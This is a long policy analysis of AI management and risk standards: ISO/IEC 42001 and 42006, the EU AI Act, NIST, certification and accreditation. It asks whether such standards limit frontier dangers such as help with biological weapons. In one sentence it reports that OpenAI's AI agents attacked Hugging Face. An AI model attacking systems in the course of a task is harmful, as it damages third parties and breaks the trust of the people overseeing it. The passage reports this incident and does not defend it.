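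Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would not be enough because the Act regulates individual AI systems. A company that supplies a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage the system's dangers to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The company also needs a quality management system to ensure that it complies with the Act. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company could leave the screening software out of scope. If it included the software, it would set its own criteria for how often the software could wrongly reject a qualified applicant. The standard requires a commitment to meet the law but offers no method for showing that the software does.

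ISO/IEC 23894 has a similar problem, because it starts from the organisation's objectives. Under the standard, the organisation should consider an applicant's right to fair treatment, whereas under the Act the purpose of the process is to protect that right.

JTC 21 is therefore preparing a separate quality-management standard for the Act. Roberts and Ziosi, citing Soler-Garrido and colleagues (2024), note, however, that many of the standards meant to support the Act derive from ISO/IEC ones. A European standard can take its vocabulary and the order of its steps from SC 42 and add what the law requires.

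This shared origin helps companies that work in both China and Europe. SESEC expects European companies with an AI Act compliance programme to find that it overlaps considerably with GB/T 46347 in how risks are identified, analysed and monitored. The overlap is unlikely to extend to which risks are acceptable. For example, evidence that a company's hiring software respects fundamental rights in Europe would not show that it avoids "ideological erosion" in China.

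In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, according to a report in the National Law Review. JTC 21 may need much of the extra time, since Germany was still collecting comments on its draft about human oversight until 7 October 2026. Until the Commission cites the finished standards, following them gives no presumption of conformity, and suppliers have to work out what to do from the Act itself.

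### NIST's framework and American state law

The United States has adopted both main texts unchanged, ISO/IEC 23894 as INCITS (2023) and ISO/IEC 42001 as INCITS (2024). As in Australia and Sweden, adoption does not require companies to follow them.

The US government's own guidance comes from NIST, which published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, less than two weeks before ISO/IEC 23894 appeared. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST also provides a mapping between this framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The table below roughly compares the two structures, in much less detail than an official mapping.

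| NIST function | What it covers | Closest parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk | Clause 5 on leadership, and the controls on policies and internal organisation |
| Map | The purpose and setting of a system, and the people it may affect | Clause 4 on context, and the impact assessment in clause 6 |
| Measure | Analysis and tracking of risks | The risk assessment in clauses 6 and 8, and clause 9 on evaluation |
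| Manage | Decisions on which risks to treat, and how | Risk treatment in clauses 6 and 8, and clause 10 on improvement |

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 match closely because both describe a cycle in which an organisation finds risks, judges them, acts and checks the result. However, NIST's framework describes outcomes that an organisation may choose to pursue, while ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that an auditor can check. A company that has worked through NIST's framework will have much of the evidence an auditor wants, but it may lack the internal audits, management reviews and statement of applicability that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Neither document sets a maximum acceptable error rate.

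State legislatures can give legal weight to both NIST's federal framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in 2024, required companies that use high-risk AI to have a risk management programme. It named the two texts as benchmarks for judging whether a programme was reasonable, and accepted other frameworks that were at least as strict. A company could use whichever framework it chose in its defence.

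Colorado's legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, and has reconsidered it since. The 2024 wording therefore shows how a state can use the standard, but it may not reflect what Colorado companies must do today.

### Adoption in Asia and Australia

Australia adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes in February 2024, about two months after it was published, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*. The catalogue entry for Singapore Standards' *SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024* (2024) also lists it as identical to the international standard, and India has kept the international text too.

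Japan took longer, and JSA's *JIS Q 42001:2025* (2025) appeared on 20 August 2025. The Information Processing Society of Japan prepared the draft. The standard's cover gives the international number beside the Japanese one. Japanese law requires a review of the text within five years, about the same interval as ISO's reviews.

These adoptions require little of governments, since ISO/IEC 42001 is compatible with almost any national law. The table shows where each jurisdiction has kept SC 42's text, adapted it or used its own.

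| Jurisdiction | Subject | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI management systems | Adopted, apparently unchanged except for the title | GB/T 45081-2024 |
| China | Risk management | Adapted, with a grading system and named risks | GB/T 46347-2025 |
| China | Safety of generative AI services | Replaced by a national text | TC260's requirements, in effect since November 2025 |
| EU and other CEN-CENELEC members | Vocabulary, risk management and AI management systems | Adopted unchanged | European editions of ISO/IEC 22989, 23894 and 42001 |
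| EU | Quality management under the AI Act | Replaced by a European text | Separate standard in preparation at JTC 21 |
| United States | Risk management and AI management systems | Adopted unchanged, alongside NIST's framework | INCITS editions of ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 |
| Singapore, India and Australia | AI management systems | Adopted unchanged | National editions of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Japan | AI management systems | Adopted, with the ISO/IEC number on the cover | JIS Q 42001:2025 |

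## Who holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and what does it show?

A company can declare itself that it follows ISO/IEC 42001. If its customers want more assurance, it can pay an outside auditor to examine its management system and issue a certificate. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate from the auditing firm Schellman Compliance (Anthropic, 2025). The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which belongs to the American standards body, accredits Schellman.

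### Who checks the auditors

Most customers can't judge whether an auditing firm, or certifier, is competent, so they rely on the judgment of a national accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain or CNAS in China. Accreditors evaluate one another.

| Organisation | Standard it must meet | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company, such as Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier |
| Certifier, such as Schellman | ISO/IEC 17021-1 for all management system auditors, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | A national accreditor |
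| Accreditor, such as ANAB | ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors from other countries |

The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC, 2026) requires a new applicant to have operated for at least three years and to have accredited at least two organisations in each field for which it seeks recognition. Staff from other accreditors then read the applicant's files, visit its offices and watch it assess a certifier. The evaluators' employers lend them free of charge, and the accreditor under evaluation pays their travel costs. APAC keeps the report confidential, with a few exceptions, and repeats the evaluation at least every four years.

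Some certifiers work without accreditation. In November 2025, BSI, Britain's national standards body and a large certifier, warned of a "wild west" as firms rushed to advertise AI audits (BSI, 2025). BSI had just become the first certifier with a UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, so it had a commercial reason to give this warning.

### Recognition in other countries

A worldwide arrangement among accreditors is meant to let a certificate from one country be accepted in another. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran it for certifiers until the end of 2025. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) then took over from IAF and its counterpart for laboratories. According to *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter circulated by the Australian accreditor NATA, existing recognition continues without a break.

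IAF's *Annex 1* divides recognition into main scopes, such as the certification of management systems in general, and sub-scopes for particular standards. ANAB has a sub-scope for information security, which covers ISO/IEC 27001, the standard companies follow, and ISO/IEC 27006, the standard their auditors follow. But in August 2026, ANAB's *International Recognition* still listed no sub-scope for AI, either worldwide or in the Asia-Pacific region. ANAB accredits auditors of AI management systems, and its foreign peers accept its work on management systems in general, but they don't appear to have evaluated the AI part separately.

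APAC lists AI management systems as a possible sub-scope, so its members can seek recognition for them. China has been a full member of the worldwide arrangement since 2001, according to a directory kept by iTeh Standards, a reseller of standards. That membership covers management systems generally and doesn't show whether other accreditors recognise CNAS's work on AI.

Members of the arrangement promise to treat each other's accreditations as equal to their own and to encourage customers and regulators to do the same. Customers and regulators have made no such promise, so a German hospital or a Chinese ministry can still insist on an auditor it knows. Global ACI therefore offers a model clause for laws and purchasing contracts that accepts certificates from any auditor whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". Under a strict reading, a buyer could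 reject an AI certificate if the accreditor lacked the AI sub-scope.

Certifiers' behaviour suggests that recognition is incomplete in practice. BSI (2026), already accredited by UKAS and the Dutch accreditor, RvA, added an ANAB accreditation in March 2026 and said that this would give the American market confidence. DQS (2026), a certifier based in Frankfurt, had obtained ANAB accreditation two weeks earlier. If American customers readily accepted British or German accreditation, ANAB's would be much less useful to these firms.

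### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to auditors of any management system, such as those for quality, energy or bribery. In July 2025, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for auditors of AI management systems. Accreditors have begun to build it into their procedures. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from the Indian accreditor, lists the clauses of both standards and requires a certifier to show where its documents meet each clause.

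Many of the clauses protect the auditor's independence, because the client chooses and pays the certifier. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not advise clients on their management systems, and should normally wait two years before certifying a company whose internal audits it has carried out. ISO/IEC 42006, largely reproduced in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), extends the ban on advice to information security, data protection and risk management. A certifier can't avoid the ban on internal audits by calling them inspections. It may teach public courses and point out room for improvement, but it may not recommend a specific solution.

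The standard also requires each auditor to have a university-level education, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and recent experience of auditing management systems. Few people had audited an AI management system when the standard came out, so until the end of 2027 a team leader can count information security audits instead.

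Someone who spent most of their career in data protection and one year on customer-service software could therefore qualify. The audit team as a whole must know the client's field, and it can bring in outside experts. ISO/IEC 42006 gives examples of fields that include image recognition, fraud detection, healthcare and retail. Its competence requirements don't mention tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. A certifier that audits a frontier developer would have to decide for itself whether its team needs such expertise.

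Before the audit, the client must tell the certifier what information it will withhold, which may include source code and raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the system properly without that information. If it can't, the audit must wait until the two sides agree on access. The standard thus allows a client to be certified without showing its code or training data, provided that the certifier judges the remaining evidence sufficient. The details that ISO/IEC 42006 adds to the certificate do not include what the client withheld.

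### Audits over three years

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets a three-year certification cycle that begins with an audit in two stages. In the first, the auditors read the client's documents and judge whether the client is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to find out whether people do what the documents describe. A serious failure to meet a requirement blocks the certificate until the client corrects it, while a minor one requires only an acceptable plan to correct it.

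The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit, which need not cover the whole system. Before the three years end, they repeat the full audit. If the client no longer meets the requirements, the certifier can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope.

At the electricity supplier with the chatbot, the auditors might pick one risk, such as the disclosure of another customer's data, and follow it from the risk assessment to the control, and then to the records of the control at work. They would also read the internal audit report about the model that changed in March and ask what the supplier did about it. Under ISO/IEC 42006, an audit team should be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. If the chatbot had given a stranger someone's address, the cause might be a skipped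 risk assessment or an untested update.

The auditors would not test the language model behind the chatbot, and would judge the supplier's own test results only against limits the supplier had set. A certificate therefore doesn't show that a model is accurate, fair, secure or unable to help with a weapon. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services.

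Testing an AI system itself is part of product certification, which is separate from certifying an organisation's management system. BIS's draft *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) allows a scheme to combine the two by setting requirements for the AI system and also requiring the organisation that uses it to hold a certificate such as one for ISO/IEC 42001.

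The timing of audits also limits what a certificate can show. A frontier developer may release several models between two annual audits. If its procedures stay the same, its certificate stays valid, and the auditors may check the records for only some of the releases, months after the public began using the models.

### How many certificates exist

The ISO Survey, published each year, is the usual source for counts of valid certificates for ISO's management system standards. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification company's summary of the 2024 edition, covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. The survey therefore gives no count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for China, the United States or any other country.

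The survey may not have started collecting data on ISO/IEC 42001, which was only a year old at the end of 2024. The standard's absence does not show that the number of certificates was negligible, because the same edition includes ISO 29001, a quality standard for the oil and gas industry, with just 26 certificates.

| Standard | Subject | Certificates in 2024 | Sites covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,474,118 | 2,321,640 |
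| ISO 14001 | Environment | 676,232 | 1,176,389 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | 96,709 | 179,877 |
| ISO 29001 | Quality in oil and gas | 26 | 27 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI | Not counted | Not counted |

Even after the survey adds ISO/IEC 42001, its totals will need careful reading. The count for ISO 9001 rose by 76 per cent in a year, from 837,978 in 2023. Companies have used that standard for decades, so its use is unlikely to have grown that fast. A change in which certifiers or countries supplied data more plausibly explains the rise, and a similar change could make one country seem to overtake another in ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

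GlobalSTD says the figures come from the accreditors' online database of certificates, which would leave out certificates from unaccredited auditors. A count also gives a certificate for one small department the same weight as one for an entire company. A high total for China or the United States would show that many organisations there had paid for an audit, but not how much of their AI the audits covered.

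BSI, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, reported in March 2026 that 26 per cent of organisations were taking steps to align with the standard. "Taking steps" could mean anything from reading the standard to passing an audit, so the figure is hard to compare with the view of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed, who thought take-up was low.

### Frontier developers and the scope of their certificates

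Companies in China obtained certificates within months of the standard's publication. In July 2024, SGS's *Issuing China's First ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2024) announced a certificate for OrionStar Robotics, a robot maker. The China Quality Certification Centre, CQC (2024), certified Alibaba Cloud, the company behind the Qwen models, on 28 August. CQC also called its certificate the first, apparently meaning the first it had issued, and said it was the first in the world from IQNET, an international network of certifiers.

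Anthropic announced its certificate on 13 January 2025, describing itself as one of the first frontier laboratories to have one. Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud both obtained their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so their auditors began under the general rules for management systems. On a three-year cycle, Alibaba Cloud's certificate would come up for renewal in August 2027 and Anthropic's around the beginning of 2028.

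Other large AI companies seem to hold certificates too. A blog post by AI CERTs, which sells AI credentials, names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence, and the names alone don't show what each certificate covers. Company announcements are also an unreliable way to count certificates, because a developer may show its certificate only to customers who ask. A company in Europe or elsewhere that has announced nothing may still hold one.

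The scope matters because two certificates for the same standard can cover very different work. A developer that trains a language model and sells access to it could limit the scope to "the provision of language models to business customers through a cloud service". The auditors would then mainly examine, for example, what customers learn about the system, which events the company logs and how it handles incidents. If the scope were "the design, training and release of language models", they would also have to examine where the training data came from, how the company assessed a model's effects before release and who approved it.

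Anthropic's announcement refers to "our AI management system" and doesn't define its boundary. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. The page directs users of consumer products to a different page. This suggests that the certificate mainly covers services for businesses, but it could also cover the development of the models behind them. Customers can check the wording of the certificate through Anthropic's Trust Center.

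For Alibaba Cloud, the holder's name is even less informative. The company rents out computing power, sells AI services and develops models, and a certificate could cover any or all of these activities. Without the scope statement, knowing that the company has a certificate isn't enough to tell whether an auditor examined how it trains Qwen.

A customer who wants to know what a certificate covers should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version of the statement it is based on, so the customer can at least check that the document is the one the auditors saw.

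### Reasons to certify and what the certificate signals

A certificate can help a company sell AI to other companies faster. A bank considering an AI supplier can accept the certificate instead of sending its own auditors, and the supplier can use one audit for many customers. Anthropic's help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO 27001 and other security credentials that corporate buyers commonly request. Anthropic also said it hoped the certificate would further assure partners and the public of its commitment to AI safety.

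Exporters have a further reason to seek certification. The Chinese companies at the April 2026 symposium in Beijing wanted foreign markets to recognise Chinese tests, and an internationally recognised certificate is one of the few documents that already exist for this purpose. Accreditors have also encouraged certification. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) presents its scheme as support for the country's plans for responsible AI. Laws can also increase demand for certificates, as Colorado's 2024 act would have done.

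Sceptics can point out that none of these reasons depends on safer AI. A certificate is a useful signal only if it is much harder for a careless company to get than for a careful one. ISO/IEC 42001 makes it somewhat harder, because a company with no inventory, assigned responsibilities or records has to create them. But a careless company with good administrators can choose a narrow scope, set itself loose limits and document that it keeps to them. OrionStar, which makes service robots, and Anthropic, which makes frontier language models, hold certificates for the same standard, although their products pose very different dangers.

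Certificates are also open to doubt because a certifier loses income when a client goes elsewhere. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to show that financial pressure does not affect their decisions, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to hold insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. These rules make blatant favours risky but do less to stop certifiers from routinely accepting thin risk assessments, which an accreditor would notice only if it looked closely at individual audits.

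The case for certificates is strongest for ordinary uses of AI. The electricity supplier found a second AI tool and an unannounced change of model through its own procedures, and a certificate means that an outside auditor returns every year to check that those procedures still work. For a frontier developer, the danger its models pose and what it does about that danger matter much more, and a management audit examines these only as far as the developer's own procedures address them. If the developer had included its frontier safety framework in the management system, an auditor could check whether staff had run the tests it promised, but the developer would still judge for itself whether those tests were good enough.

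The announcements record only that a company passed its audit, so they can't show whether certified companies behave differently. A fair test would follow companies from before their first audit and compare them with similar ones that never applied, for instance by how often their systems cause harm or how quickly they correct faults. Simply comparing certified and uncertified companies could mislead, since careful companies may be more likely to apply. Long-term evidence will take time, because even the earliest holders will not finish a three-year cycle before the very end of 2026.

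## Do the standards limit frontier risks or only prescribe procedures?

Auditors who certify a frontier developer under ISO/IEC 42001 check its work against limits the developer set for itself. A standard could go further and set the limits. Before judging whether any SC 42 text does this for AI's most dangerous abilities, it helps to decide what such a limit would have to contain.

### Five tests for a frontier-risk norm

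The closest precedents for standards that limit frontier risks are the safety frameworks that frontier developers write for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the frameworks of this industry body's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These frameworks typically have an "if-then" structure. If a model shows a dangerous ability, the developer adds safeguards, and if the safeguards fall short, it restricts or pauses the model.

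A standard that did the same would pass five tests:

1. It names a severe danger, such as help with a biological weapon, so that no developer can leave this out of its risk assessment.
2. It fixes a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers action.
3. It sets the time for testing, for instance before every release.
4. It obliges the developer to hold a model back, or stop training it, if the model is over the threshold and the safeguards are inadequate.
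5. It requires someone outside the company to assess the tests or their results.

A text must meet all five criteria to work as a limit that others can trust. If it doesn't say when testing must happen, a developer could test a model a year after release. If it doesn't require developers to hold back dangerous models, a developer could document a model's dangers thoroughly and still sell it. The criteria are strict, and some developers' frameworks would fail the one on outside assessment.

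The table applies the tests to the five SC 42 texts closest to the subject. The entry for TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI, is based on the October 2024 outline.

| Text | Severe danger named | Capability threshold | Time for testing | Duty to hold back or stop | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None, only foreseeable misuse in general | Left to the organisation | Risk assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes | Only under the organisation's own release rules | Optional |
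| ISO/IEC 23894 | None | Left to the organisation | Advice only | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | None, only effects on people and societies in general | Left to the organisation | Advice only | None | None |
| TS 8200 | Loss of control over a system | None | Checks of the controls, with a later review | None | None |
| TS 25568 (outline) | CBRN weapons, hacking and loss of control | None | None | None | None |

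None of the five texts contains a capability threshold or requires a developer to stop at a level that someone else has chosen. ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005 could not impose such a requirement because they are guidance.

The part of ISO/IEC 42001 that comes closest to naming a severe danger is its advice on effects on society. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition mentions national security and malfunctions that can kill people, as in self-driving cars. It also advises organisations to analyse how others could misuse their systems, but does not mention weapons.

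Chinese experts led the only two texts that name a severe danger. This is weak evidence of Chinese concern about such dangers, since the idea for TS 25568 came from an international planning group. But it counts against the view that Chinese participation keeps mentions of severe dangers out of the committee's texts.

Failing the test on outside assessment is weaker evidence about the committee's intentions than failing the others, because ISO tries to keep its standards neutral about who checks conformity. According to Filip, the trustworthiness group cut a phrase about self-assessment and third-party audits from the scope of its standard on nudging for this reason. A law, customer or certification scheme can require an outside check, but an SC 42 standard that did so would face the same objection.

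### Developers' frameworks and risk standards compared

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the safety frameworks of five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta) with international risk standards. The main standards are ISO 31000 on risk in general, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI, ISO/IEC Guide 51 on how to write safety into standards, and ISO 14971 on medical devices. The memo goes through risk management step by step, from assigning responsibility to reducing the risk.

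The frameworks are much more specific about dangers than the standards. They start from a short list, typically CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, whereas the standards describe how to look for risks and leave users to decide which ones to include. The frameworks also connect test results to decisions. Meta's thresholds determine whether it stops development, withholds the model or releases it. Anthropic tied each threshold to a set of security and deployment measures.

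Some of the frameworks' testing methods have no counterpart in the general standards. Microsoft looks first for early signs of a dangerous ability and carries out a deeper assessment only if it finds them. Google tests a model with the kind of extra software that users are likely to build around it, since a model can do more with tools. The frameworks also cover safeguards that ISO/IEC 23894 rarely deals with, such as filtering out misuse and releasing a model in stages. Several provide for outside experts to test the model or give advice, on varying terms.

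The standards give clearer reasons than the frameworks do. ISO 31000 and ISO 14971 define "risk", while most of the frameworks leave its meaning implicit. OpenAI's is an exception because it uses marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. The frameworks also seldom explain why a threshold is where it is. Anthropic gave one of the clearest explanations when it said it had modelled its levels loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

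The largest gap is that it is unclear how much harm a threshold represents. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The frameworks mostly describe a catastrophe in words and identify abilities that could lead to it, without estimating how likely it is or how many people it would harm. The same level may therefore represent different risks in two fields, such as biology and cyberattacks, or at two companies.

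ISO 14971 also has a stricter rule for reusing evidence. A medical device maker may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically working out how the differences could affect safety. Meta uses comparable models to choose its tests, and Anthropic has used the size of the improvement over earlier models to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. According to the memo, it is unclear whether either company examines the differences as systematically.

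Ziosi and colleagues conclude that future standards should combine the two. A frontier standard would specify in advance the actions each result can trigger, including withholding a model. It would also require a developer to justify its thresholds and link them to the severity and likelihood of harm.

### Limits of the comparison and later changes

All five developers are American or, like the London-based Google DeepMind, American-owned, so the memo can't show whether Chinese or European developers' policies have the same strengths and gaps. It also compares documents, and acknowledges several times that a company may do internally what its framework leaves out. Two of its 23 authors, Enrico Panai and Tom Lebrun, have had roles in SC 42's work, which gives them expertise but also an interest in standards as a solution.

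The memo deliberately excluded ISO/IEC 42001 from its focus because that standard governs a company's processes as a whole. This makes standards look weaker on incident reporting. The memo found no explicit treatment of channels for reporting serious incidents in ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 or Guide 51, but ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for staff who raise concerns, for outsiders who report harm and for telling users about incidents. Including it would have done little to narrow the gap on thresholds.

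The frameworks have also changed since the memo, which covers 2025 versions. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI planned to revise its rules after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A developer can therefore weaken or strengthen its own limit within months, without anyone else voting on the change.

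### A certified developer finds a biological danger

Suppose a developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the design, training and release of its models. Before releasing a new model, it gives volunteers with no scientific training written problems that its biosecurity advisers devised to resemble planning a biological weapon. Of every 100 volunteers, 10 solve the problems with only an internet search, and 40 solve them with the model's help.

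ISO/IEC 42001 required the developer to assess the consequences of foreseeable misuse, but it did not require this trial. A discussion among staff might have satisfied an auditor. Once the developer has the trial's result, several duties apply.

The developer must include the finding in its impact assessment and then in its risk assessment, where estimating the "realistic likelihood" of the harm leaves much room for judgement. The trial shows that the model helps people solve written problems, but not how many would try to make a weapon or whether they could do the laboratory work. One developer could call an attack unlikely, while another could decide that even a small chance of a mass killing is too high.

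Next, the developer compares the risk with its own criteria. If these already rule out meaningful help with weapons, it has to reduce the risk. If they cover only lawsuits, outages and unfair treatment, it has to decide what to do without a clear answer from them.

If the developer chooses to reduce the risk, it must work out which controls it needs. Annex A contains nothing on dangerous knowledge, so the developer has to design them itself. It could train the model to refuse such questions, block accounts that keep asking them, or limit the model to customers it has vetted. It must also check that the measures work. The check might show that they reduce the share of volunteers who solve the problems from 40 in 100 to 25.

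The standard then makes "the designated management" responsible for accepting the remaining risk. The developer chooses who that is, and could choose the board or the executive in charge of the product, whose bonus may depend on the release. The standard does not require consent from a government, an independent biologist or the certifier. It also does not require the developer to report its findings to a government, though the developer must determine whether any law requires this.

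An auditor who examined the case later could object if the developer had done any of the following:

- left the trial out of its impact assessment, or ignored the assessment when it judged the risk
- failed to assess the risks again before a significant change
- changed its method so much between two assessments that nobody could compare the results
- let someone without the authority accept the remaining risk
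- never checked whether the new safeguards worked
- released the model in breach of release rules that it had adopted under the standard

The developer could lose its certificate over some of these objections. But if it had followed every step and broken no law, contract or rule of its own, the auditor could not object to 25 successes in 100, just as an auditor could not object to the 3 wrong answers in 100 that the electricity supplier allowed its chatbot.

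### The same case under a framework with a threshold

Suppose the developer also has a framework that bars it from releasing a model that gives novices substantially more help with biological weapons than they can get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of threshold that developers apply in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability" threshold, marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. The second determines whether the developer may deploy the model, or continue training it, once the safeguards are in place.

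In the trial, the model raises the number of successful volunteers from 10 to 40, which puts it over the first threshold. Staff don't have to debate whether biological weapons matter to the company, because the framework settled that before anyone had seen the result or set a launch date. They add the same safeguards and test again. If 25 volunteers in 100 still succeed, the developer doesn't release the model. If better safeguards bring the number down to 11, about the same as with a search engine, the developer may release it.

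The company still makes the decision. In the versions that Ziosi and colleagues studied, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive judged whether some measures were sufficient and shared plans with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI had an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee for oversight. An outside reviewer could give feedback but had no veto.

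The choice of baseline can also make the threshold ineffective. Suppose a competitor has already released a model with which 38 in 100 volunteers succeed. The new model adds 30 successes compared with a search engine but only 2 compared with the competitor's model, so the developer could argue that holding it back would protect almost nobody. If each company reasons this way, the danger grows with every release, although no single release adds much. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids it but can put a careful company at a disadvantage when others go ahead, and the Forum regards the choice as unresolved. A common standard could help by giving competitors the same baseline.

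The two approaches work better together. If the developer wrote the threshold into its release rules under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor could treat a release over the threshold as a failure to conform. The developer could still rewrite the rule under the standard, as long as it planned and documented the change.

### The committee's own list of gaps

The trustworthiness working group has acknowledged that its texts do not cover safety as a whole. In his October 2024 report, Filip compared the group's work with a list of characteristics that trustworthy AI should have. Recent or approved projects dealt with functional safety, explainability, quality, controllability, oversight, bias and transparency. "Safety (in general)" was still outstanding, as was robustness for AI other than neural networks.

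Experts use preliminary projects to develop ideas before a formal proposal. The six then under way concerned ethics, human oversight, reliability, the conditions a system is designed for, the testing of algorithms other than neural networks, and labels with facts about a system's trustworthiness. None was about safety in general. Filip also said there was a need for verifiable requirements that could support regulation, which suggests that the group knew the limits of guidance.

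The list is two years old and covers one working group, so it does not show what the whole committee has done since. It also does not show that a text on general safety would cover biological weapons. ISO/IEC 42001 describes safety as the expectation that a system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". An engineer would normally take these to mean intended use, perhaps with some foreseeable mistakes.

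The Frontier Model Forum similarly contrasts risk management in industries such as aviation, which is mainly about accidents, with frontier frameworks, which give more attention to deliberate misuse. A general safety standard modelled on aviation could fill the gap on Filip's list and still not address people who want a model's help with a weapon.

### Procedure as a first step towards limits

Defenders of the committee can reply that people must agree on terms and procedures before they can set a limit. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours works because regulators and manufacturers agree on what counts as catastrophic and count flight hours the same way. For AI, regulators and developers would first have to decide whether to count models, users, conversations or attempted attacks.

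The thresholds in developers' frameworks are hard to compare because the companies define the dangers differently and rarely state how likely the harm is. Shared definitions of risk, remaining risk and responsibility would let a government ask two developers the same question and understand both answers.

SC 42's texts build on one another. The essential references in the outline for TS 25568 include ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894, the committee's vocabulary and its model of an AI system's life cycle (ISO/IEC). TS 25568 uses an existing procedure for finding and treating risks and adds a list of dangers specific to generative AI. The standard on human oversight extends TS 8200 in much the same way.

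ISO/IEC 42001 could accommodate a limit without being rewritten, because it already leaves room for whatever the law requires. If a law or contract capped the help a model may give a novice, a certified developer could add the cap to its criteria, and its auditors would have a figure to cite.

Developers set risk thresholds without a common vocabulary, which counts against the claim that procedure has to come first. They began to publish thresholds in late 2023, around the time ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, and by mid-2025 more than a dozen companies had published frameworks. These thresholds are rough, but they can still stop a release, which even a precise vocabulary cannot do. Shared terms therefore seem necessary for comparing limits across companies and countries, but not for setting them.

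Another objection is that common procedures may reduce the demand for limits. A government that can point to certified companies may feel less pressure to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a company may prefer an annual audit to a rule that could delay a product. There is no direct evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 has had this effect, but it is plausible because supporters give up little by agreeing on procedures, and most of the companies that already hold certificates would gain nothing from a stricter standard.

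The difficulty of agreeing on values is sometimes a reason to start with procedure, but it may apply less to extreme dangers than to everyday ones. The Frontier Model Forum argues that governments generally recognise extreme risks across borders, and that international law already covers some of them. Views on bias or offensive content vary much more between cultures. By this reasoning, a ban on helping people make biological weapons would be easier to agree on than a definition of fairness. However, the Forum represents American companies, and governments that agree a danger exists may still disagree on how to test for it. Even definitions of a catastrophe differ. Britain's National Risk Register sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage, while the American emergency agency FEMA refers to "extraordinary levels" of casualties and disruption without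 giving a number.

The published version of TS 25568 will be a fair test of whether procedural standards lead to limits. The draft's clause on analysing catastrophic threats is empty. If the experts fill it with a method for measuring how much a model helps a novice cause such harm, the committee will have moved from listing dangers towards setting a threshold. General advice to consider these threats carefully would leave the decision to each organisation, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

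## Can standards bodies write a frontier AI standard in time?

TS 25568, the Chinese-led text on generative AI, is one of several unfinished projects that could extend formal standards to cover severe dangers. The table lists the main projects.

| Project | Organisation | Subject | Severe dangers named so far | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594202x | INCITS, United States | Risks unique to frontier AI | Cyber and biological threats | Call for participants, June 2026 |
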